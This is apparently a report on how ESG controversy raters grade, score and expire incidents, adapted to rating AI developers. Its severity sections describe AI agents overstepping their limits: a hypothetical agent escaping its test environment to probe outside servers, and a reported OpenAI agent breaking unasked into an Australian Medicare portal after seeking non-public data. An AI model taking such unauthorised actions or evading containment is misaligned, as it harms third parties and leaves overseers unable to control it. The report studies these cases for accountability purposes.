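Morningstar then hired Michael Newton, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alejandro Wolff, a retired American ambassador, to examine the research method itself. They interviewed staff and had access to a company database. Their brief covered bias against Israel and companies that do business there, but not bias in any other direction or whether the research missed real abuses.

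Sustainalytics had a small incidents team, which relied on an outside provider to search the media for negative coverage and considered each source's credibility. In *Independent Experts Initial Report*, Newton and Wolff (2024) objected mainly that a reliable newspaper can accurately report an unfounded accusation. They feared that uncorroborated allegations would count as much as proven violations, and that protesters could then have a "squawkers veto" over lawful business. But they also accepted that Sustainalytics could not realistically investigate every report itself.

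Newton and Wolff made seven recommendations. The most important was to abolish an incident type called "Occupied Territories/Disputed Regions", the only type that depended on where a company operated. Incidents of this type from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict made up 0.1% of all incidents. They also wanted analysts to leave out uncorroborated reports, name the human right at stake in each controversy, and have a legal expert to consult. The other recommendations called for better guidance on human rights, a ban on mentioning countries unrelated to an incident, and more consistent language across products.

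Newton and Wolff observed that a committee reviewed events in categories 4 and 5, but events in categories 1 to 3 usually got only a check by a colleague. They thought errors were more likely in these lower categories. They found one company in category 2, "moderate", whose summary described the impact and risk as "significant", the word for category 3. Any rater who reserves careful review for the worst cases, including a rater of AI developers, will probably make the same kind of mistake.

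Sustainalytics abolished the incident type in April 2024. In December it also stopped covering human rights issues connected to disputes over adjoining territory. The excluded areas include Kashmir, Western Sahara and what Sustainalytics calls the Israeli-Palestinian conflict area. Morningstar's *Progress Report on Changes to Sustainalytics ESG Ratings and Research* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that research on such issues is less likely to be objective, reliable or consistent.

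In *Independent Experts Supplemental Report*, Newton and Wolff (2024) approved the reforms and found no company with a human rights controversy connected to its activities in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict area. We can learn very little from that result, because Sustainalytics no longer covered the subject. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with their first report, in which they argued that the general human rights category would still capture any demonstrable abuse. A company that contributed to abuses in Western Sahara could now avoid a case.

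AI raters may feel similar pressure over military use, where the facts are hard to establish and opinions are strong, as with the reports about Claude and the Minab strike. A rater can record such a report as an allegation, state what is unconfirmed, and update the case when the military investigation ends. This seems much better than excluding military use altogether.

### Appeals and the European rules

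A company needs a way to correct false information about itself. The European Union's Regulation 2024/3005 requires a rating provider to notify a company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. The provider must also supply the underlying data free of charge on request.

Companies and users of ratings can complain about the sources, factual errors, how the provider applied its method, or whether the rating represents the company fairly. Staff who had no part in the rating must investigate the complaint. Other interested parties, such as campaign groups, can submit "reasoned concerns" if they give their names and positions, and larger providers must try to answer within 30 working days. Providers must keep records for at least five years in a form that lets someone reconstruct the rating.

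These rights are limited. Providers must give notice before the first rating, so the law doesn't clearly require them to give it again each time they add a controversy. ESMA's *Application of two working day notification period* (2025) confirms that the duty covers ratings issued on or after 2 July 2026. The European Union requires providers to use reliable sources, but it lets them choose their method and does not tell them to verify each allegation.

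The law probably covers many controversy scores. ESMA's *Defined ranking system* (2026) explains that a rating expresses the provider's value judgement in two or more predetermined categories, including a minimum and a maximum. A controversy scale from 1 to 5 appears to meet this test, unlike a plain list of incidents.

The regulation now applies, but most of the authorisation work is probably still under way. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* gave medium and large providers until 2 November to apply. Those that notified ESMA of their plans can keep operating while it decides. ESMA has 25 working days to check that an application is complete and then 90 to 120 working days to decide, so some decisions may not come until spring 2027.

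ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) shows that the first registrations took effect on 13 August. The registered providers include Germany's Creditreform Rating and Italy's Ecomate, and all are registered under a temporary regime for small providers. That regime can last three years and does not include the main appeal rules, which are the two-day notice and the complaints procedure.

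A non-profit that rates AI developers free of charge is exempt from these rules, but it should still adopt the notice, the complaints procedure and the record-keeping. However, two working days is too short for a developer to investigate an allegation that its model contributed to a death.

### Where to find AI incidents

Six kinds of source are available, and the two that come from legal reporting duties are closed to the public.

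| Source | What it contains | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, reviewed by human editors | Yes |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents that software collects from news in many languages | Yes |
| Company disclosures | Misuse reports, research papers, statements after an incident | Only what the company publishes |
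| Court filings | Complaints, evidence, rulings | Often in the United States, except for sealed documents |
| Reports under California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents that developers report to the state | No |
| Reports under the EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | No |

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Human review slows the AI Incident Database but improves its records, so Stanford uses it as its main source. A rater can use the OECD's monitor to find leads and the AI Incident Database to check whether an editor has examined them. Both databases depend heavily on press coverage, which favours some companies over others.

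Neither database is a record of developers' conduct. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025 as examples, but names the AI's developer only in the one about Grok. In another, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans. In the third, fraudsters copied the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer. If nobody can establish which model the fraudsters used, no case is opened against any developer. This favors developers whose models leave few traces in their output.

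Company disclosures can reveal incidents that no journalist could find, such as Alibaba's rogue agent and the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported. RepRisk doesn't use anything companies say about themselves, so a rater following its approach would lose this evidence. A rater has more reason to trust a company when it reports its own failure than when it praises its own safety work. The admission may still be incomplete, so the rater should treat it as evidence only of what the company concedes.

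**Court filings** mix weak and strong evidence. A complaint gives the plaintiff's version of events, and a news story about it adds no evidence. Attached exhibits may be much more useful if they include chat logs or internal emails. A ruling is stronger evidence still, but it may concern something other than AI, as the verdict against Meta did. The rater should therefore read the filing itself.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives developers 15 days to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts these reports from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office must publish a yearly summary, but with anonymised and combined information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and it requires the authorities to maintain confidentiality.

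A rater therefore can't assign incidents to a developer from either set of reports. The Californian summary could still show how many incidents are missing from the public record. If it covered twelve incidents in a year and a rater had found only three that met the same legal definition, the rater would know that a clean public record was weak evidence of good conduct. Raters can also ask each developer how many reports it has filed, and publish the answer or the refusal. Once an incident becomes public, they can ask when the developer told the authorities.

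### A recommended intake rule

The following procedure takes its grouping from Sustainalytics and its dialogue with companies from ISS STOXX, and adds a hearing for the other side.

1. Search for every developer on the same dates and with the same terms, in English and in the language of its home country. Cover news, both incident databases, court records, regulators and the developer's own publications.
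2. Open a case when an identifiable source connects a specific event to a named developer or its model, and describes a harm or a near miss. One source is enough.
3. Add later reports of the same failure to that case. Open a new one if the harm continues after the developer announces a fix.
4. Find and read the original evidence, and save a copy.
5. Send a draft to the developer and, where possible, to whoever made the allegation. Give both ten working days, and publish their replies with the case.
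6. Grade the evidence for each important claim, and date every change of grade.

The grades should show who has confirmed a claim and how.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Alleged | An identifiable source makes a specific claim, but outsiders can't check the evidence |
| Documented | Outsiders can inspect or reproduce the evidence, or several sources with separate knowledge support the claim |
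| Admitted | The developer confirms the claim |
| Officially found | A court, regulator or public inquiry has examined the evidence itself and upheld the claim |

An official statement shouldn't automatically get the highest grade. For instance, a Chinese state agency said Z.ai's app collected too much data, but the rater would need to know how the agency tested the app before treating this as a finding. Findings under appeal should keep their grade but carry a note, as they do at ISS STOXX.

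If a developer doesn't reply, the grade should stay where it is. Anthropic's silence about the Minab strike, for example, proves nothing either way.

Claims should affect the conduct score only once they are rated "documented". Until then, the case should appear in the public record without points. Scoring every allegation immediately would be faster, but it would let a rival or an angry customer lower a developer's score with one unsupported accusation. Waiting will leave some true allegations unscored for months, particularly at secretive companies where employees can't safely share documents. The rule that several sources with separate knowledge can document a claim should help, since three former employees who describe the same meeting may be convincing without leaked emails.

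Grading each claim separately stops a developer from settling a whole case by admitting the least damaging part. In Developer A's case, the claim that fraudsters used the model is graded as alleged in March and as admitted in June. The claim that managers ignored a warning stays graded as alleged until the regulator's finding in October. From June to October, the score counts the misuse but not the alleged negligence, though readers can see both.

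## Scoring severity and the company's role

After opening a case and grading the evidence, a rater decides how severe the case is and how responsible the company is for it. MSCI publishes unusually exact rules for this, and an outsider can apply its thresholds to an AI developer.

### MSCI's rules

MSCI's analysts start with the nature of the harm, which depends mostly on whether anyone can repair it.

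| Nature of harm | Harm to people | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious (permanent) | Death, permanent disability, torture, rape, enslavement | Someone uses the data for terrorism or extortion |
| Serious (long-lasting) | Debilitating injury or illness, major property damage | Identity theft, major financial loss |
| Medium (repairable) | Minor, treatable injury or illness | Unauthorised access to medical or financial data without evidence of misuse; a regulator's investigation |
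| Minimal (slight or potential) | Harm that critics only expect; a procedural failing with little damage | Unauthorised access to other user data, with no actual harm |

Analysts then rate the scale of impact, usually by the number of people affected. Data breaches have their own, much higher thresholds. Analysts can also rate scale by the places involved.

| Scale of impact | People harmed | People in a data breach | Places involved in a data breach |
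|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely widespread | 1,000 or more | 1 million or more | 5 or more countries |
| Extensive | 25–999 | 50,000–999,999 | 1–4 countries and at least one national authority |
| Limited | 10–24 | 3,000–49,999 | 3 or more local or state governments |
| Low | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 3,000 | – |

Environmental cases use measures such as the area damaged, and many governance cases use sums of money. The two ratings together give the severity.

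| | Extremely widespread | Extensive | Limited | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very serious** | Very severe | Very severe | Severe | Moderate |
| **Serious** | Severe | Severe | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Medium** | Severe | Moderate | Minor | Minor |
| **Minimal** | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Minor |

Special circumstances can raise or lower a case's severity by one level. Severity rises if the event harmed a vulnerable group or a natural World Heritage site, or if the company allegedly obstructed an investigation, covered up the event or punished workers who spoke out. It falls if the case concerns an event or product that ended at least 20 years ago, such as the sale of asbestos, so this reduction won't apply to chatbot cases for a long time.

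The company's role is direct if its operations, products or services allegedly caused or contributed to the harm, or if its staff allegedly behaved badly. The role is indirect if the company's only link to the harm is a business partner or a government customer, if third parties misused its product, or if an unfinished investigation leaves its part uncertain.

Severity and role then determine the score and the flag. These are the scores for an open case:

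| Severity | Direct role | Indirect role |
|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 0 (red) | 1 (orange) |
| Severe | 1 (orange) | 2 (yellow) |
| Moderate | 4 (yellow) | 5 (green) |
| Minor | 6 (green) | 7 (green) |

A case gains one point when the company has settled part of the matter and a second point when it has settled all of it. A company with no cases scores 10.

Moving from very severe to severe changes the score by one point, while moving from severe to moderate changes it by three. Most of the arguments worth having about a case will therefore be about whether it is severe or moderate.

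### Developer A's three incidents

Suppose Developer A has three unsettled incidents, and the evidence for each has reached the grade "documented".

- A leak exposes the records of 5,000 users, including their payment details. Nobody appears to have used the data.
- During a test, an AI agent leaves its test environment and starts probing outside servers. A network monitor cuts its connection before it gets into any of them.
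- A family sues over the death of a user who had discussed suicide with Developer A's chatbot.

The leak could score 6 or 1. Access to financial data is medium harm, and 5,000 people is a limited scale for a data breach, so the case is minor and scores 6. But harm in at least five countries counts as extremely widespread, and the users of a popular AI product probably live in that many. By that test, the leak is severe and scores 1. MSCI calls its thresholds indicative and doesn't say which test takes precedence. The previous version, MSCI's *ESG Research Controversies Methodology* (2025), was even looser, because harm in "multiple sovereign states" was enough for the top level. A rater of AI developers should drop the country test and count people, because almost everything these companies sell is available worldwide.

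**The escaped agent** did minimal harm at a low scale, so the case is minor and scores 6. MSCI might not open a case, because a case requires a reported harm or misconduct that makes harm possible. Without a case, Developer A would keep a 10 for the incident.

The death is very serious harm at a low scale, which makes the case moderate. It scores 4, a yellow flag, if Developer A's role is direct, and 5, a green flag, if it is indirect. Under MSCI's separate test for the health effects of products, the harm might be serious instead of very serious, but the case would still be moderate.

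If the user belonged to a vulnerable group, the case would become severe and score 1. However, MSCI limits these groups to indigenous peoples; national, ethnic, racial and religious groups that United Nations human rights bodies have identified; and people in or from countries in an international armed conflict. It explicitly excludes groups defined by age. The severity rating therefore doesn't rise when a 16-year-old dies by suicide, though it could if the user were an adult refugee from Ukraine. A rater of AI developers should replace this list, which may suit mining companies but doesn't suit chatbots, with one that includes children and people in a mental health crisis.

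MSCI's thresholds for deaths are also lenient. A case with nine deaths is moderate, one with ten is severe and one with 25 is very severe, and deaths beyond 25 don't raise the severity further. If an analyst counted only the eight people killed in Tumbler Ridge and treated the killer's use of ChatGPT as misuse, OpenAI would get a 5 and a green flag. Counting the wounded could raise the severity, but a rater could still reasonably set the threshold for "severe" at two or three deaths from the same failure.

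### Carelessness, which MSCI leaves out

MSCI considers whether a company hid the harm afterwards, but not whether it was careless beforehand. RepRisk does consider carelessness. Its analysts rate severity as low, medium or high based on the consequences (none, injury or death), the extent (one person, a group or a large number of people) and the cause (accident, negligence, intent or systematic behaviour). RepRisk's overview doesn't explain how analysts combine the three judgements.

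The cause of an incident matters more to a conduct score than to a score of reputational risk. Developer A's leak might have come through a flaw that nobody knew about, or through one that its engineers had reported three months earlier. MSCI's rules give the leak the same score in both cases, although only the second reveals much about how the company behaves.

The simplest fix is to add negligence to MSCI's list of circumstances that raise a case by one level. The leak through a known flaw would then be rated moderate and score 4. Negligence is hard to prove from outside the company, so the increase should apply only when the specific claim that someone ignored a warning is at least documented.

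### Harm to others and financial risk

Morningstar Sustainalytics analysts used to combine several factors in one category: the depth, breadth and duration of an incident's impact, who was accountable, how much media coverage it had received and how exceptional it was for the industry. Since September 2025, they have assessed impact and financial risk separately, according to Sustainalytics' *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025). For impact, they consider the gravity and spread of the harm, what the company did to repair it and how much of it is attributable to the company. For risk, they estimate how much of the company's value the event could destroy, adjusted for the company's financial health.

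A rater who scores harm to others can copy the impact assessment and ignore the risk assessment. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025) took the opposite approach for the main ESG rating, announcing that it would use only the risk assessment of events and that events in categories 1 and 2 would no longer affect it. A harm that costs its developer nothing could therefore leave that rating unchanged.

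The old test of exceptionality fits AI poorly because about nine companies make up the whole industry, and a careless practice they all shared would count as normal. The four new impact factors do not include exceptionality, although Morningstar Sustainalytics still lists it among the things its analysts look for.

It is also a mistake to count a company's repairs in the severity score, because a good apology can make the original harm look smaller. The European rating group EthiFinance avoids this in its *Controversy analysis Methodology* (2025). Its analysts describe the company's response to the worst cases but leave it out of the severity score.

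The rest of EthiFinance's formula shows how averaging can give a severe harm a low score. It averages the impact on the company, the impact on others and the company's responsibility, with each criterion scored from 1.5 to 5. Suppose one user's death gets 5 for intensity and 1.5 on every other criterion. The impact on others is then 3.25 and the other two parts are 1.5 each, so the whole case scores about 2.1, close to the 2 that EthiFinance labels "No Significant Controversy".

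### The problem with near misses

The most important weakness of these scales for AI is how they treat harm that hasn't happened. MSCI rates it as minimal, and its example is a protest against an unbuilt oil pipeline. A low rating makes sense there because the critics are making a forecast, but in the case of Developer A's agent, a safeguard did fail, and another one stopped the agent.

MSCI's rules put both in the same class. Its matrix rates a case with minimal harm as moderate at worst, unless a special circumstance applies. An agent that came within minutes of shutting down a country's power grid would therefore score 4 at worst, the same as the lawsuit over one death.

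Ignoring near misses may be tolerable for ordinary industrial harms, because there are enough real accidents to learn from. But many people who rate frontier AI developers worry mainly about catastrophes that have never happened. Lowering a developer's score after such a catastrophe would help nobody, so near misses are among the few useful warnings that a conduct score could include.

### The Medicare breach

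In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

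OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. A rater should hold OpenAI responsible for the delay in telling the government, but not for the two delays within the government.

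The actual harm was small. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data and that, according to the government, the agent accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". (The article dates the breach to 18 July, but the parliamentary documents and Coker put it in June.)

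Under MSCI's rules, this is a minor case in which the company played a direct role, so it scores 6 and gets a green flag. An analyst who treated it as a data breach could score it 4, because the government opened an inquiry and a national authority was involved. Either way, OpenAI would get about the same result as a company that had leaked a few thousand payment details.

Most of that good result was luck. The agent broke in without anyone telling it to, and OpenAI apparently didn't notice for weeks. Marles likened the data to something behind a fence that wasn't "particularly high", and said the worry was that the agent had climbed it unasked. The agent had first tried to get more sensitive data, and only the Institute's own defences kept it out.

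The company's response was mixed. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and created an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, covers other such events, in which agents gained unauthorised access to the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with breaches at other companies, so a rater would have to check the original reports. Some of these now come from the developer. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of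 unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

### What the law counts as a serious incident

Legal definitions mostly have the same gap. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare them.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
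- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses don't count. The Act sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for harm to infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other harms.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone is injured or dies. The third is any harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act originally set thresholds of 100 deaths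 or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's leak | Only if an AI system's failure caused it and it breached fundamental-rights law | No |
| Developer A's escaped agent | No | Only if it deceived Developer A and materially increased catastrophic risk |
| The user's death | Yes, if the chatbot led to it | Probably not |
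| The Medicare breach | Apparently not | Apparently not, without evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI |

A rater who counted only legally reportable incidents would therefore overlook most near misses, including the Medicare breach. Incident databases include near misses. The OECD, for example, recorded *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) because the flaw, which researchers found and OpenAI fixed, could have led to harm. But being listed in a database does not show how severe an incident was, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

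### How nuclear power and aviation treat near misses

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reports of many events that could be precursors to a disaster, even if they came nowhere near causing one. In 2024 an operator reported that a secondary containment, one of the barriers against a release of radiation, hadn't worked for eight hours. MSCI would probably rate such an event as minor.

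The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), maintained by the International Atomic Energy Agency, also gives weight to near misses. It runs from 1 to 7 and has separate criteria for harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and loss of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards between a fault and an accident. Raters assess loss of defence in depth by considering how bad the consequences could have been and how many safeguards were left. An event that harmed nobody can reach level 3. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, which disabled safety systems but released no radiation, is rated 3.

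According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. Pilots and airlines are more willing to report mistakes if a report doesn't lead to punishment. A conduct score assigns blame by design, so a rater who examines near misses can't simply adopt aviation's protections for those who report them.

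### Scales made for AI

Several researchers have published severity scales for AI harms. Most of them extend much further than MSCI's, whose top level starts at 1,000 people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five severity levels, with examples for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. Level 4, "severe", covers up to a million deaths, or financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels of potential harm, from a diplomatic disagreement with small trade sanctions to a nuclear war between major powers.

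These scales can distinguish a disaster from a catastrophe, but they would put almost everything AI developers have done so far near the bottom. Developer A's leak and the death of its user might be only one level apart. MSCI's scale, by contrast, separates small cases well but rates 1,000 deaths the same as a million. A rater can keep MSCI's levels for harm that has happened and use the AI scales to judge how bad a near miss could have been.

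*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses differently structured data on 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of the same ten kinds of harm. Separate ratings avoid putting a privacy breach and a death on one scale, and a rater could publish them next to the overall severity. But the analysis treats a 0 as no recorded harm, so the ratings could still fail to show a near miss.

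### A second axis for potential harm

A rater of AI developers should score each case twice, once for the harm it caused and once for the harm it could have caused. The score for potential harm can follow INES and combine the worst credible outcome with the number of the developer's own safeguards that remained to prevent it.

| Worst credible outcome | Two or more safeguards left | One left | None left |
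|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable harm | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
| A death, or lasting harm to many people | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
| Mass deaths, or an AI system that nobody can shut down | Moderate | Severe | Severe |

The case takes the worse of its two severity ratings, which MSCI's table then converts into a score. Potential severity is capped at "severe" because a near miss shouldn't rank with a disaster that killed people. INES has a similar cap at level 3.

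Developer A's agent was probing outside servers, and a break-in could have caused lasting harm to many people. The one remaining safeguard, the network monitor, worked, so the case is moderate and scores 4 instead of 6. If the monitor had been switched off and the agent had stopped only because it ran out of time, the case would be severe and score 1.

In the Medicare case, none of OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent. The worst credible outcome is the exposure of sensitive medical data, since the agent had tried to obtain such data the same morning. The case becomes severe and scores 1, with an orange flag, which seems to fit the concern the breach caused in Australia better than a green flag would.

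Anybody can imagine a terrible outcome, so raters need a strict rule on evidence to limit speculation. The rater has to point to something in the event itself that made the outcome credible, such as the agent's earlier attempt, and publish the reasoning in a sentence or two. The claim that "a future model might do worse" is not enough. Two people should also score the potential harm separately before they compare results. They will still disagree more often than they would about a count of victims, but a rough estimate of potential harm is better than assuming it was close to zero.

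The objection from aviation is harder to answer. If Developer A loses two points for an escaped agent that it could have kept quiet about, it may not report the next one. A rater could therefore lower the potential severity by one level if the developer discloses the event within 15 days of discovering it (California's deadline) and the same failure hasn't happened before. Developer A's score could then return to 6. OpenAI would get no reduction for the Medicare breach, because it took at least 29 days to disclose it. No severity scale can stop a developer from avoiding penalties by never looking for such events.

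### When misuse is the developer's responsibility

MSCI treats harm from third parties' misuse of a product as indirect, which adds a point to the score. This is sensible for most products. A carmaker, for example, isn't responsible when a bank robber escapes in one of its cars. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers has far more control over misuse than a carmaker does, because it can monitor conversations, refuse requests and close accounts.

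It seems best to classify the developer's role by how difficult the misuse was. The role should be direct if an ordinary request was enough to produce the harmful result, and indirect if users had to defeat safeguards that work against most people or if their requests looked innocent. Terms of use don't count as a safeguard, because prohibiting misuse doesn't prevent it.

The Grok images show how much a score can depend on the company's role. xAI at first blamed users. MSCI's table lists the sexual abuse of minors as very serious harm, and if an analyst applied that to generated images and counted at least 1,000 victims, the case would be very severe. It would score 1 if users were responsible for the misuse and 0, the only score with a red flag, if xAI's role was direct. Grok made millions of sexualised images within two weeks, thousands of them depicting children, so the requests can't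 have required much skill, and xAI's role should count as direct.

Developer A's fraud case, from the discussion of evidence above, has a different result. The company's role is indirect because a request for a friendly letter to a pensioner looks innocent. If 40 pensioners lost much of their savings, the harm is serious and its scale is extensive, which makes the case severe. The case scores 2 in June, when Developer A admits that fraudsters used its model. In October the regulator finds that managers had ignored a warning. The role stays indirect, but the negligence raises the case to very severe and lowers the score to 1.

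Under the same rule, the Tumbler Ridge case, now rated moderate with an indirect role, would become severe and fall from 5 to 2 if documents confirmed that OpenAI rejected its employees' advice to call the police. Anthropic's hacking campaign case would not become more severe on the facts published so far, since the company found the campaign itself, banned the accounts and alerted the victims. Anthropic would have less of an excuse if another group succeeded with the same method.

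Harm involving government customers is harder to score. MSCI treats harm that reaches a company through a government contract as indirect, but a developer knows its government customers and can negotiate what they may do with its model. If it agreed to the use that caused the harm, its role should be direct. If evidence confirmed that Claude had a part in targeting the school in Minab, the number of deaths would make the case very severe, and it would score 1 with the role treated as indirect. For now the claim is only an allegation and should not affect the score.

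For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the rater should judge how much control the developer had at the time of release, when it could still have withheld the model. After release, the developer can't monitor conversations or close accounts, and users can remove the safeguards. MSCI bases a company's role on its control over the harm, so a developer could otherwise reduce its responsibility for misuse by giving up control. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could do serious damage without safeguards, and it published the weights anyway, the rater should classify its role in that damage as direct.

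## How long an incident should count

A rater also has to decide how long a case should affect a company's score. If cases never expire, the oldest companies accumulate the longest records, however well they behave now, but if cases expire quickly, a company can wait for a scandal to stop counting. ESG raters use widely different decay rules, which set how quickly old cases lose weight.

### Three decay rules

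LSEG has the simplest rule. It looks back two years, and the weight of an event falls in a straight line from 1 to 0:

weight = 1 − (age in days ÷ 730)

An event therefore counts half after a year and nothing after two, whatever the company does in the meantime.

RepRisk lowers a company's whole index over time instead of discounting each incident separately. After a significant incident, the index stays level for 14 days. If nothing new appears, it then drops by 25 points every two months until it reaches 25, and takes another 18 months to reach zero. A company at 70 would therefore leave the high-risk band, which begins at 50, after about two months and reach zero after about 22.

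Incidents affect RepRisk's letter ratings for longer, because the ratings use the highest index value of the past two years. A peak of 70 stays at 70 for two years and then follows the same downward curve, so it takes almost four years to clear.

MSCI accounts for a case's age through its status, which can be ongoing, partially concluded, concluded or archived. Archiving removes the case from the company's profile. MSCI may change the status if a court or an independent audit clears the company, the accusers withdraw, the company deals with the problem, or criticism stops. Criticism counts as stopped when none has been reported for one year in a moderate case, two years in a severe case or three years in a very severe case. MSCI archives a case one year after marking it concluded. Minor cases skip the concluded stage, and MSCI archives them one year after opening them.

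The table follows a single incident that nobody reports on again. It assumes that the RepRisk index starts at 70 and that the MSCI case is severe, with the company playing a direct role.

| Months since the last report | LSEG weight | RepRisk index | MSCI case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 38 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 22 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 14 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 6 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
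| 36 | 0 | 0 | Archived |

After a year, LSEG has taken away half of the incident's weight, RepRisk has taken 80% off the index, and MSCI has changed nothing.

### Developer A's three incidents, some time later

Suppose Developer A's data leak became public 180 days ago, its AI agent's escape 60 days ago, and the lawsuit over the user's death 540 days ago. Nobody has reported anything new since. This example uses only LSEG's formula, because LSEG's controversy categories have no obvious place for a leak or an escaped agent.

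| Incident | Age in days | LSEG weight | What MSCI would still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 180 | 0.75 | A minor case with a score of 6, for another six months |
| Escaped agent | 60 | 0.92 | A minor case with a score of 6, if MSCI opened one |
| User's death | 540 | 0.26 | A moderate case with a score of 4 while the lawsuit continues |

LSEG's formula gives the agent incident, which harmed nobody, three and a half times the weight of the death, only because the death is older. MSCI handles this better because it keeps more severe cases open longer and doesn't close a case for lack of news while legal action is under way.

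But MSCI's result depends on how long the family can keep up the lawsuit. If the family had run out of money and dropped the suit after a few weeks, MSCI could have concluded the case a year later. The case would now score 6 instead of 4, with a green flag instead of a yellow one, and it would disappear after another year, even though the chatbot might be just as dangerous as before.

### Silence is not repair

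MSCI's examples of ongoing cases include an oil spill that the company has reportedly not cleaned up and an allegation of forced labour that the company denied without publishing evidence. Under the silence rule, MSCI may conclude either case once enough time has passed, "regardless of any additional actions taken by the company".

A concluded case gains the same two points whether the company repaired the damage or the press stopped covering it. For a very severe case in which the company had a direct role, three years without news raise the score from 0 to 2 and change the flag from red to yellow. A red flag makes a company fail MSCI's screens for international norms such as the UN Global Compact, but a yellow flag doesn't.

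An incident can go quiet because journalists move to other stories or because victims who settle a lawsuit often lose the right to discuss it. Companies can also silence people themselves, as Meta did when it stopped a former director from promoting her memoir. A rating that closes cases after quiet years would reward companies for doing this. MSCI treats a case as more severe if a company punishes workers who speak out, but it still counts quiet years toward closing the case.

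How long an incident counts also depends on which sources the rater accepts. Jewish Federation of Cape Cod's *Coalition Applauds MSCI’s Actions to Safeguard Against Bias in ESG ratings* welcomes MSCI's removal of several Israel-related controversies after a period without new allegations, and its decision to stop basing such cases on sources linked to the boycott movement against Israel. Both steps may protect against bias, as the coalition believes, but a rater that accepts fewer sources will also reach a period without new allegations sooner.

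Dropping incidents too soon can also discard a good warning. Under LSEG's formula, the campaigners' 2013 reports on car emissions would have stopped counting by June 2015, three months before the American authorities accused Volkswagen. Only the renewed criticism of September 2014 would still have counted, at about half weight.

MSCI has two decent reasons to close a case when new reports stop. It measures reputational risk, and a scandal that everyone has forgotten probably does a company less damage. It also doesn't check allegations, so an expiry date protects companies that can't disprove a false accusation. Neither reason matters much for a rater who scores harm to others instead of reputational risk and who excludes unsupported accusations by counting only documented claims.

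### What MSCI changed in October 2025

MSCI made its memory shorter in October 2025. The differences appear when MSCI's rules from early 2025 are set beside the current ones.

| Rule | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence needed to conclude a moderate case | 2 years | 1 year |
| Silence needed to conclude a severe case | 2 years | 2 years |
| Silence needed to conclude a very severe case | No such rule | 3 years |
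| Further wait before archiving a moderate case | 1 year | 1 year |
| Further wait before archiving a severe or very severe case | 3 years | 1 year |
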